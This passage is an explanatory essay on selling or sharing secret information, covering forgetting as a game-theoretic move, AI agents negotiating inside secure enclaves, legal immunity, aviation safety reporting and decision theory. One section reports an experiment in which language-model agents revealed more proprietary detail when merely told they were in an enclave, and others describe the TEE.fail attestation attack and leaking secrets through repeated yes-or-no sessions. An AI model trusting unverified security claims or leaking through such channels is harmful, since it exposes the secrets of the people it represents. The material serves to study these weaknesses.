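Breaches of a confidentiality contract are hard to prove, and a buyer with its own research programme may fear a lawsuit over something it discovered independently. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*, cite a survey in which nearly half of 243 corporations required inventors to waive confidentiality before they would look at an unsolicited idea. In their model, an inventor with a strong idea may voluntarily waive confidentiality to attract bidders. Inventors with weaker ideas then do the same, because insisting on protection would keep buyers away.

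### Forgetting as a move in a game

The paradox would disappear if the buyer could give the information back. Game theorists usually rule this out by assuming perfect recall. A player has perfect recall if, whenever it cannot tell two positions in a game apart, it has seen and done exactly the same things on the way to both.

Schlegel and Sun replace this assumption with an imaginary pill that a player may take once, before any of its moves. The player chooses which observations the pill erases. Afterwards it cannot distinguish positions that differ only in what it has forgotten, and it cannot recover the memory. The pill does not directly change anyone's payoffs. The player remembers taking it, and the other players see it do so.

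The other players have to see the receiver forget, because forgetting in secret would not change their behaviour. For example, if the second charity took the pill in front of the first, it could undo the damage done by surveying its donors. The two-day seller could also earn more by visibly forgetting its customer.

Sometimes forgetting helps only if several players do it together. Schlegel and Sun imagine a gang that extorts money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will offer more. One owner gains nothing by forgetting the murders, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners take the pill at a meeting the gang attends, another killing will not build the gang's reputation. In the new equilibrium, owners make low offers and the gang accepts them.

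With the pill, a sale of information could work like this:

1. The buyer pays the price to an intermediary.
2. The seller shows the buyer the information, and the buyer checks it.
3. If the buyer wants the information, it keeps it and the seller gets the money.
4. If not, the buyer takes the pill and the intermediary returns the money.

Without the pill, every buyer would ask for a refund. If a refund requires taking the pill, a buyer who has paid 5 prefers to keep information worth 8, for a gain of 3, but would rather forget information worth only 2 and get the 5 back. The seller can still offer the rejected information to someone else. If the buyer keeps the information, they can ask the seller to take the pill too, so that the seller can't sell it again.

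In the shared-plan example, the second charity would read the plan and then either sign up to the joint purchase or forget what it had read. It couldn't exploit the plan, because that would require remembering it without signing. It therefore signs, since signing gets it 3 and forgetting gets it 0.

People cannot forget on request, but Schlegel and Sun argue that artificial agents could. A copy of a language model could examine a secret, report a decision and then lose everything it had read. The owner of the secret would need assurance that no other copy survived.

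### Negotiating inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that isolates a running program so that even the machine's owner cannot read the program's data. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

Stephenson and colleagues propose that an inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into an enclave to negotiate for them. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the investor's agent assesses it and makes an offer within a budget. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor together. If either withdraws, the enclave deletes the session. Stephenson and colleagues compare this to an "ironclad NDA" (non-disclosure agreement).

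In the model, an idea's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which can be read as £0 to £1 million. Suppose the inventor can earn a fifth of that value alone. If the inventor revealed the idea without protection, the investor would take it and pay nothing, so the inventor reveals nothing. Inside the enclave, the agents split equally any value beyond what the inventor could earn alone. For an idea worth £800,000, the inventor could earn £160,000 alone, so the agents split the remaining £640,000 into two shares of £320,000. The investor pays the inventor £480,000 and gains £320,000.

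A seller can also use cryptography to prove that an idea has a certain property without revealing anything else about it. But the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, expects a forklift, and receives an elephant. An agent that sees the whole idea would notice the difference.

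An enclave may not be safe enough for a very valuable idea, because the reward for breaking into it rises with the value of what it holds. Stephenson and colleagues would therefore divide the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that only k of them acting together could reconstruct it. Suppose the k providers would share the secret's value ω if they escaped detection, and would each lose C if someone caught them. If q is the probability of detection, collusion does not pay as long as

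(1 − q) × ω/k ≤ q × C, or ω ≤ kqC/(1 − q).

Their example has five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret. They assume that a breach by one provider has a 0.5 per cent chance of being detected and that a conspiracy is much easier to notice, so three colluders have a 4.4 per cent chance of being detected. The limit on ω is then 0.138 × C. They value a provider's enclave business at about $7.5 billion, so if detection would destroy that business, the arrangement can protect a secret worth about $1 billion. An inventor with a more valuable idea should reveal and sell only a part worth that much.

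Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the limit depends heavily on them. The limit would fall to about $340 million if each provider's breach could be detected only independently of the others, and to about $38 million if there were a single provider.

### When the agents make mistakes

The investor's agent may also misjudge what to pay. In the model, the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share of the idea's value, and the investor sets a budget to limit overpayment. Ideas are worth £500,000 on average, so an investor whose agent made no mistakes would expect to gain £200,000. The correct price for the best possible idea is £600,000, so the investor can set that as its budget.

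If the agent's offers can be wrong by up to £400,000 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely, an investor without a budget limit would expect to gain nothing. With the limit, the investor's expected gain stays positive until the maximum error reaches £600,000. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the two safeguards preserve most of the benefit of trading.

That conclusion is too optimistic. Half of the offers are too low, and the inventor's agent rejects all of these, however small the error, so the two sides lose half of the total gain. Errors of up to £200,000 reduce the investor's expected gain from £200,000 to about £56,000. When the errors are small, the investor can recover much of this loss by telling its agent to offer slightly more. For example, if errors never exceed £50,000, adding £50,000 to every offer raises the investor's expected gain from about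 £88,000 to at least £150,000.

### How language models respond to evidence of security

The model also assumes that the inventor's agent will reveal the idea when it is safe to do so. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this. They had earlier given language models a private negotiating zone of this kind in the board game Diplomacy, and the models formed fewer and weaker alliances than without it.

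In the new experiment, a buyer's agent asked an inventor's agent for full technical details. The researchers ran each combination of ten models and ten inventions five times in each of four scenarios, for 2,000 runs in all. Every prompt explained the enclave proposal and told the inventor's agent to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. A judge model scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing every proprietary detail.

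| Information given to the agent | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no enclave, and messages may leak | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| The agent is in an enclave | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.750 | 0.894 |
| The agent is in an enclave, and a check confirms it | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.219 | 0.926 |
| The agent is in an enclave, but the check fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.437 |

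All ten models disclosed more, on average, when the prompt merely included a claim that they were in an enclave. A dishonest buyer could make the same claim without using one.

A successful check increased disclosure in seven models and reduced it in three, compared with the claim alone. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.531, and at least half its replies in this scenario revealed nothing. That may show distrust, but the model may also have struggled to combine the check with a full answer.

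Every model disclosed less after the check failed. The average score fell by 0.377 between the third and fourth scenarios, which are the experiment's cleanest comparison because they used identical prompts and differed only in the result of the check. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect signs of danger but do not reliably recognise safety. The claim about danger needs qualifying, because GPT-5.2 still revealed more than two-fifths of the details after the check failed, and GPT-4o revealed more than three-fifths after a warning that messages might leak.

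The check was a software tool that returned a prepared answer, and no real enclave was involved. Each agent wrote only one reply. A sensible negotiator might hold something back in a first reply even in perfect safety, so a low score does not prove distrust of the surroundings. Newer models may respond differently.

### Hardware flaws and hidden copies

An agent that trusted every valid attestation could still make a serious mistake. In late 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats current enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to the account that Schneier reproduces, the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard, and must also compromise the core of the operating system. The attack takes three minutes. SecurityWeek reported that it can extract the keys used to sign attestations,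 and an attacker could then run AI programs without enclave protection. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the charities should not negotiate on a computer that either of them owns. A cloud provider also has that access, but it has little reason to steal a plan for a woodland. For a billion-dollar secret, the attack undermines the calculation above, because a provider that could forge attestations might be much harder to catch. Several providers using the same chips would also share the same weakness.

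Even a sound enclave controls only the copies inside it. It can't erase notes the second charity made earlier, or stop the charity from learning about the sale elsewhere. The enclave must also limit what the agents can send out, because an agent that could write a report after a failed negotiation could include the whole plan.

An agent that can only answer "accept" or "withdraw" can still leak information, though less of it. The second charity could tell its agent to withdraw only if the wood lies north of a certain river, then ask for another session with a different question. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The first charity should therefore limit the number of sessions as well as what each one can reveal.

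### What a refusal or a deal gives away

A single honest refusal can also reveal information. In Schlegel and Sun's game, a buyer who has taken the pill remembers taking it, and so knows that it saw the information and did not think it worth the price. Suppose the second charity knows of three equally likely woods that might be for sale, and would refuse only the one beside the motorway. If its agent withdraws, the charity knows which wood the plan concerns. The agent could partly hide this by also refusing a quarter of the acceptable plans at random. After a refusal, the charity would then be only 67 per cent sure that the plan concerned the wood by the motorway, but it would lose a quarter of the good deals.

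Other buyers may also draw conclusions from a failed negotiation. Suppose an idea is worth the same to every buyer, and is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. Buyers might offer up to 6 for it unseen, but once they learn that someone inspected it and refused to pay 5, they will offer no more than 2. The seller therefore has a reason to keep failed negotiations private.

In other cases, the negotiation or the deal reveals the idea. Schlegel and Sun give the example of an oil company whose offer to buy someone's house suggests that there is oil underneath. They propose that negotiators forget their discussions once outside the meeting room, but this does not help if the householder recognises the buyer. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, merely announcing a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. *Little patents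 and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) likewise models imitation as depending on what a competitor infers about the size of an innovator's advance.

The first charity faces this problem as soon as it invites the second into an enclave. An invitation to discuss "a woodland purchase" reveals that a wood is for sale, and the second charity's staff will remember it even if their agent forgets. An invitation to discuss joint projects in general would reveal less, especially if the charities held such sessions every month.

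Forgetting also protects the first charity only if the negotiation fails. An inventor who receives full payment when the idea leaves the enclave needs no further protection from the investor. But the charities need several weeks to raise money and complete the purchase, and the second charity will know the plan throughout. It could still buy the wood alone, unless the agents' agreement makes that unattractive.

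## What should be agreed before disclosure, and what does it cost?

The staff of the second charity can't erase what they hear about the woodland. Once they know the plan, they will have it in mind whenever they discuss land, so the two charities need to settle terms while the first can still keep quiet. They could do this in four steps:

1. The first charity describes the kind of information it has and how much harm a leak would do, but leaves out the content.
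2. The second says what it can accept. It might agree to six months of secrecy but refuse to stay away from every wood in the county.
3. They settle who may know, what those people may do with the information, how long the terms last and which exceptions apply.
4. The first charity explains its plan, or decides not to.

Asking how much a leak would matter often shows that a promise of secrecy is unnecessary. Many disclosers only want the receiver not to spread the news widely, and a reasonable effort is enough for them. A promise is more serious, because breaking it gives the discloser good reason to trust the receiver less in future. If people feel obliged to promise secrecy whenever someone asks, most of them will eventually break a promise, so anyone with a grudge can choose which of them to blame.

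"Keep this private" can also mean several things. The second charity might have to hide the name of the wood, keep the news from the developer, or conceal that there is a secret at all, which few people can do under questioning. It needs to know whether it may tell its trustees and whether it may ask one person outside the project for advice. The charities may also see the information differently. If the first regards the plan as its property, it will expect the second to ask before using it, but if it only worries about the plan reaching the wrong people, it may be happy to leave that to the second's judgement.

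The description in the first step already reveals something. Suppose the second charity knows of 40 sites that both would like to own, eight of them woods. "We know of some land" leaves 40 possibilities, "we know of a wood" leaves eight, and "we know a family that wants to sell its wood" may leave one. A vaguer description reveals less but makes it harder for the second charity to judge the terms. Even the vaguest description reveals that the first charity is withholding something, unless the two agreed standing terms for all their meetings before either had a secret.

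### Three promises

The second charity could promise not to tell others the plan, not to act on it, or not to act on it against the first charity.

| Promise | What the second charity could still do |
|---|---|
| Not to repeat the plan | Buy the wood alone |
| Not to act on the plan | Only what it would have done without hearing the plan, which excludes the joint purchase |
| Not to act on the plan against the first charity | Join the purchase, or use the plan in any other way that does the first charity no harm |

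A promise not to act against the first charity suits the shared-plan example best, but it requires the second charity to judge whether each decision would harm the first.

Secrecy is the easiest of these promises to keep, because it concerns what the receiver says. The others concern the reasons for what it does, and a receiver may not know its own reasons. Suppose the second charity hears the plan and later sees surveyors in the wood. If one wood in 20 is about to be sold, and surveyors visit 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, a charity that saw the surveyors without having heard the plan would put the chance of a sale at 24 per cent. The second charity has to guess whether it would have telephoned the owner on that evidence alone, and it would like the answer to be yes. If it never telephones, to be safe, it may lose a wood it could have found without hearing the plan.

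The first charity will find it even harder to tell whether a receiver broke its promise. Imagine 100 receivers that promised not to use a plan. Twenty break the promise and buy the wood. Of the 80 that keep it, 30 per cent learn of the sale independently and buy the wood legitimately. That makes 20 dishonest purchases and 24 honest ones, so a discloser that treated every purchase as a breach would be wrong more than half the time.

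A promise about the purchase itself is much easier to check. The second charity could agree not to buy the wood alone for a year, however it learns of the sale. It would then give up the chance to find the wood independently and buy it alone. If that chance is r, and buying alone is worth 5, refusing the terms is worth 5r to the charity, compared with 3 from the joint purchase, so it should refuse if r is above 0.6. But it has to decide before it knows which wood the terms cover, so it can only estimate r.

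### Testimony that prosecutors may not use

American prosecutors face the same choice between a promise about their reasons and a promise about their acts. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution lets a witness refuse to give self-incriminating testimony. The government can compel the testimony by granting immunity, and the courts have had to decide how much immunity is enough.

In 1971, witnesses before a federal grand jury in California refused to testify because they thought the immunity on offer was too narrow. It barred prosecutors from using their testimony, or anything derived from it, against them in a criminal case. The witnesses wanted "transactional" immunity, which would have ruled out any prosecution for the offences they testified about. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their argument by five votes to two in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972).

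Derived use matters because testimony can lead to other evidence. If a witness says where he buried stolen money, the police could still dig it up and use it as evidence before a jury, even if his words could not be quoted. The court had found an immunity law inadequate for this reason in 1892. Congress responded in 1893 with transactional immunity, which remained the usual federal form until 1970. That year Congress passed the narrower law at issue in *Kastigar*.

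Under that law, prosecutors can still use the testimony against other people, and against the witness in a case for perjury, false statements or failure to comply with the order to testify. They can also charge the witness with other crimes, but they must prove that their evidence comes from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the testimony, a duty the U.S. Supreme Court restated in 2000. They may not use the testimony as a lead, or use evidence they found because the testimony led them to focus on the witness.

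Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, doubted that this would work. He argued that only the prosecutors can trace how they reached their evidence, so if the witness had no evidence to contradict them, they could meet their burden of proof just by asserting that they had not used the testimony. Even an honest prosecutor could not be sure that none of perhaps hundreds of employees had used it. Justice William Douglas, who also dissented, added that a witness who expected this might prefer to stay silent and go to jail for contempt.

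Marshall's objection is weaker when prosecutors can show that they had the evidence before the witness spoke. The charities could use the same method. Before hearing the plan, the second charity could leave with a solicitor a dated list of the sites it was already pursuing. If it later bought a wood that wasn't on the list, it would have to show how it had found the site. The list cannot settle whether a later discovery was independent, so Marshall's objection still largely applies to those discoveries.

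The witnesses in *Kastigar* had to accept the terms. The American system for reporting aviation mistakes is voluntary, so it has to offer terms that people will accept.

### Reports from pilots

In December 1974 an airliner crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, set up a programme for reporting safety problems. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the programme produced no results, partly because pilots and their organisations did not trust the agency.

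The FAA had begun granting immunity in 1968 to people involved in reported near collisions, according to its circular *Near Midair Collision Reporting*. But many in aviation believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted the data they supplied for its study of these incidents. To regain their cooperation, the FAA brought in NASA to receive and analyse the reports.

NASA now removes anything that could identify the people involved before it passes on what it has learned. It also sends back the strip carrying the reporter's name, which serves as a receipt, and keeps no copy. The FAA therefore does not have to ignore the reporter's identity when it decides whom to punish, because it never learns it from NASA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms:

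- The FAA will not seek reports from NASA, or use them or anything derived from them in enforcement action, except where they concern crimes or accidents.
- It may still act on a violation that it learns about from another source. In that case it may record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if they meet four conditions.
- The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. And the person must prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.
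- NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. NASA warns people not to submit them.

Suppose a pilot makes an innocent mistake that could lead to a suspension costing her $10,000, and the FAA has a 10 per cent chance of discovering it. If she says nothing, she expects to lose $1,000. If the FAA could use her report, reporting would cost her the full $10,000. A ban on using the report lowers her expected loss to $1,000, the same as if she stayed silent, so she has no selfish reason to report. The waiver of penalties gives her a reason by reducing her expected loss to zero.

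The original protection was wider. From 1976 to 1979, one timely report generally protected everyone involved in an incident. The FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, wanted to abolish this "blanket immunity" because the agency thought it hampered enforcement. He compromised after aviation groups and a congressional subcommittee objected.

NASA received more than 106,000 reports through the system in 2023. According to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, has received over 2.3 million in total, and has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. NASA also says that the system has never breached a reporter's confidentiality, and the FAA agrees, though both agencies have an interest in saying so.

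It is harder to tell how many accidents the system has prevented. Eisenbraun credits alerts in 1979 with getting a slippery airport runway resurfaced and charts corrected. But in an evaluation that year of whether the system had improved safety, aviation groups identified significant benefits, while the FAA's answers were largely negative. The number of reports cannot show whether safety has improved, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots become more willing to report. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA attributed the 2023 figures to greater willingness to report.

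We also can't tell how much of the response was due to immunity, because NASA's involvement, the new promises and the support of aviation organisations all came at about the same time. The near-collision study suggests that immunity alone is not enough to gain people's trust.

The second charity could separate its staff in a similar way. One person could hear the plan and tell the others only that a joint project needs a certain sum by June. The staff who choose which land to buy would not know where the wood was, so they could not use the plan even by accident. This would be difficult in a charity with only three staff.

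### What a secret costs the person keeping it

Keeping a secret takes work that the discloser rarely sees. An isolated fact is easy enough not to mention, but if the second charity's director knows about the wood, she has to watch what she says about fundraising, the developer and her summer plans. If ten people have each told her a secret, she has to check each remark against all ten and remember who knows what.

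She may also have to let bad things happen. If a colleague is about to spend a month negotiating for a meadow that the charity won't be able to afford after buying the wood, she can't warn him without hinting at the reason. If he asks whether she knows anything that might affect the budget, she has to lie, refuse to answer or break her promise. If she works out for herself that the wood is for sale, she can no longer discuss it freely, because the first charity may not believe that she would have worked it out anyway.

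A time limit makes a promise of secrecy less burdensome and more reliable. If someone has a 1 per cent chance of letting a secret slip in any month, they have a 97 per cent chance of keeping it for three months but only a 30 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years.

Adding people has a similar effect. Conjecture, a company working on AI safety, illustrated this when it published its policy for protecting research that could speed up the development of dangerous AI. If each of 30 people has the same chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is as follows:

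| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

These figures come from multiplying together 30 people's individual chances of keeping the secrets, which assumes that their lapses are independent. In practice, a confusing rule might lead several people to make the same mistake. If lapses cluster in this way, it is more likely that nobody leaks, for a given individual chance. The percentages are illustrations, and Conjecture had not measured how reliable its staff were. The calculation is still a useful warning, because at 95 per cent each, the chance that everyone keeps the secrets falls below half once 14 people know them.

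Conjecture limits each secret project to people on a written list, which also records what they may tell others. The secrecy covers whole projects because staff would struggle to track hundreds of separate ideas, though this hides some harmless information. Staff may say that they are working on something secret, and if someone asks directly, they should admit that a policy prevents them from answering. The company dismisses people who leak on purpose but treats accidental leaks more leniently, so that staff will report them quickly.

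### Exceptions

The agreement should leave the second charity free to use what it already knows. Otherwise, the first could hear that the second was interested in a certain wood, "disclose" the sale under a non-use condition, and so remove a competitor. An exception for information the second charity later learns independently prevents a similar problem. Fear of this kind of dispute is one reason many companies refuse to look at outside inventions under a promise of confidentiality.

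The exception for independent learning is also easy to abuse. A receiver that knows which wood is for sale can look for another source, such as a planning notice it would not otherwise have read, and claim to have learned of the sale there. The *Kastigar* rule would not allow this, because prosecutors may not use the testimony as a lead. The charities could likewise agree that the second charity must prove where it learned of the sale, and that a source it found only because of the plan does not count.

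An exception for wrongdoing protects people outside the agreement. Suppose a man who mistreats his colleagues confides a different incident to each of five friends, after each promises to tell nobody. Each friend starts with a 2 per cent suspicion that he is dangerous, and each incident is three times as likely if he is dangerous as if he isn't. A friend who knows of one incident puts the chance at about 6 per cent and does nothing. Their promises stop the friends from comparing notes. If they could, and the incidents were independent evidence, they would put the chance at about 83 per cent.

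But a wide exception may silence people who need help. Someone who is being abused may believe the abuse is their own fault and speak only to a listener who guarantees secrecy. The Catholic Church resolves this conflict by forbidding priests to reveal anything they hear in confession. The model rules for American lawyers allow some exceptions. For example, a lawyer may reveal information to prevent a client from using the lawyer's services to commit a serious financial fraud.

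Friends and organisations can also take a middle course by saying at the start that they will keep the secret unless they come to believe the discloser is harming people. They would then consult one or two people whom both sides trust, telling them as little as possible. The discloser still has to rely on their judgement, but can decide whether to do so before saying anything. The aviation system gives pilots the same chance by announcing in advance which reports it will pass on with the pilots' names.

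## How should you choose when someone has already predicted your choice?

Every arrangement so far has needed something to make the receiver keep to its terms, such as a court, a machine that forgets, or the receiver's hope of hearing another plan. Without any of these, the discloser can only predict what the receiver will do. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that depends entirely on such a prediction.

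A hitchhiker with no cash is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the hitchhiker will withdraw cash there and pay her. She can't enforce this, but she is very good at detecting lies. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the fare at $1,000, the loss from dying at $1,000,000, and the driver's accuracy at 99 per cent.

Once they reach the city, the hitchhiker has nothing more to gain by paying. But someone who would refuse to pay for that reason cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind. Before the driver decides, the expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a hitchhiker who would pay, and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one who would not.

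Being someone who will pay can still be better when the driver is much less perceptive than this. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a hitchhiker who won't pay, and so loses nothing if rescued, but has a 70 per cent chance of dying in the desert, for an expected loss of $700,000. If the driver recognises people who will pay with the same 70 per cent accuracy, those people expect to lose only $300,700.

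The driver is in the first charity's position. She moves first, gains if the hitchhiker keeps the bargain, and loses her time and petrol if not. Suppose the first charity can also predict, with probability q of being right, whether the second would honour its plan, and shares the plan only when it expects the second to do so. A second charity that would honour the plan hears it only when predicted correctly, so it expects 3q. One that would exploit the plan hears it only when the prediction is wrong, so it expects 5(1 − q). Honouring is therefore the better disposition when 3q > 5(1 − q), or when q is above 62.5 per cent. The hitchhiker's threshold is barely above 50 per cent, because the fare is so small compared with the value of the rescue.

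The discloser will also act on a favourable reading only if it is likely enough to be correct. If readings are right 90 per cent of the time but only one receiver in ten would honour the plan, a favourable reading is correct only half the time, and the first charity needs it to be correct at least 4/7 of the time. With 90 per cent accuracy, the first charity will share only if at least 13 per cent of receivers would honour the plan.

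David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this kind of calculation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted a straightforward maximiser, who takes the best option at every moment, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people expected to cooperate in return, even when cheating them would pay. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions imperfectly but better than chance. If people read each other well enough, constrained maximisers do better because they get opportunities to cooperate that straightforward maximisers miss. Gauthier also argued that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. Parfit disagreed, because he thought that it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally and that the acts would still be irrational.

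### Newcomb's problem

Promises and gratitude complicate the hitchhiker's choice, but Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, involves neither. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted you would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both.

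Under evidential decision theory, you use the probabilities that would be reasonable once you knew what you had chosen:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One box is therefore better, and would be at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

Under causal decision theory, your choice cannot change the probability that the opaque box is full, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. If that probability is p, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. By this theory, you should take both, whatever p is.

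Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference in statistical notation. Evidential decision theorists choose the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who do a. Causal decision theorists choose the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do a.

Causal decision theorists sometimes ask you to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and who would tell you to take both boxes whatever it held. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* (accepted by *Noûs*) uses a simpler example to explain why taking only the opaque box is tempting. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, each hold $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that you would take Lefty, and $10 if she foresaw that you would take Righty. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. But a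 friend who saw $100 in each box would think you were wasting that money, since you could take Righty for free and get the same $100. Gallow argues that the temptation arises because you control what you have reason to believe about the boxes, and mistake this for control over what is in them.

Evidential decision theory also gives an odd answer in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist refrains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, while a causal decision theorist smokes because refraining would not remove the lesion.

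Some evidential decision theorists reply that anyone who notices a craving already has the bad news, so lighting a cigarette gives them no further evidence of it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that versions of the theory that use this defence also lead to taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

To see why, suppose a crude predictor goes only by whether you studied philosophy. Half of all participants did, and 60 per cent of them take both boxes, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. If she predicts two boxes for those who studied philosophy and one box for everyone else, she will be right 60 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough to make taking one box look better on the evidence. But if you know her method, you already know what she predicted for you. Your choice gives you no further evidence about her prediction, so even an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes.

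In the preprint *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) therefore requires that participants know nothing that should change how accurate they expect the predictor to be about them. He argues that someone could build a modest predictor of this kind with present technology, and that once people picture how it actually works, they will see that they should take both boxes.

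Neal thinks near-perfect prediction is different because it would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that they were simulated, you might be that person. Suppose you think the chance of this is one half, and you want the real participant to be rich. Choosing one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in it if you are the simulation, and costs $1,000 if you are real. The average gain is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so a causal decision theorist would take one box too. This argument fails if you care only about yourself, because a simulated person gains nothing by making someone else rich.

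### When both boxes are transparent

Gary Drescher changed Newcomb's problem by making both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that you would leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both full. If you see both full, taking both gives you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and your choice gives you no evidence about the contents because you can already see them. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so they usually find the second box empty and average $11,000.

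Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. In both cases, someone gives you a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that you will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the moral overtones of the rescue, or the vividness of the money, explain the difference.

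An evidential decision theorist can lose money by looking inside a box. Suppose you are one, and the second box is opaque again, but you may look inside it for free before choosing. The predictor foresees whether you will look and what you will then do. If you don't look, you take one box and expect $990,000. If you look, you take both boxes whatever you see, and expect $11,000. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

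This is consistent with Good's theorem on free information, because his proof assumes the same probabilities whether or not the agent looks. Here the second box is full 99 per cent of the time for someone who will not look and 1 per cent of the time for someone who will, so its contents are correlated with the decision to look. A causal decision theorist standing in front of the boxes loses nothing by looking, but only because they would have taken both boxes anyway.

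### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai, who devised the example of the two-day seller, proposed that an agent should not let what it sees change the standpoint from which it judges its options. In updateless decision theory, the agent considers every policy π and chooses the one with the highest value of

Σₒ P(o | π) u(o),

where o is a possible outcome, u(o) is its utility, and P holds the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. When the agent then observes x, it does whatever the policy prescribes for x. An ordinary agent would first update P on x and then compare the acts still open to it.

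With transparent boxes, a policy specifies what to do on seeing a full second box and what to do on seeing an empty one. Taking the $1,000 from beside an empty box does no harm, because the predictor considers only what you would do if the box were full. Two policies remain:

- Leave the $1,000 when the second box is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both when the second box is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

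An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even while looking at the million.

Information is less likely to harm such an agent. The second charity did best to refuse the free donor survey, but accepting it would do no harm if the first charity could see that the second would keep to the plan whatever the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach similar conclusions with functional decision theory. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and the agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, though neither affects the other. In the same way, a predictor with an accurate model of your reasoning will reach the same answer as you. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that anyone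 who accepts this connection between the agent and the predictor must take one box. The smoking lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly compare single acts, but they prefer a version of the theory in which the agent compares policies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) sets out the theory in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Philosophy*.

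These are the average results for followers of each theory, with the same 99 per cent accuracy throughout:

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes transparent | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$990,000 | −$990,000 | −$10,990 |
| Smoking lesion, gain from smoking | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

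Sjölander complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. The table averages over everyone who might face the predictor, but among people already looking at two full boxes, those who take both leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Sjölander instead proposes judging a theory by the average result if everyone in a population had to follow it. He shows that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by that measure is one in which agents maximise a model of their own counterfactual utility.

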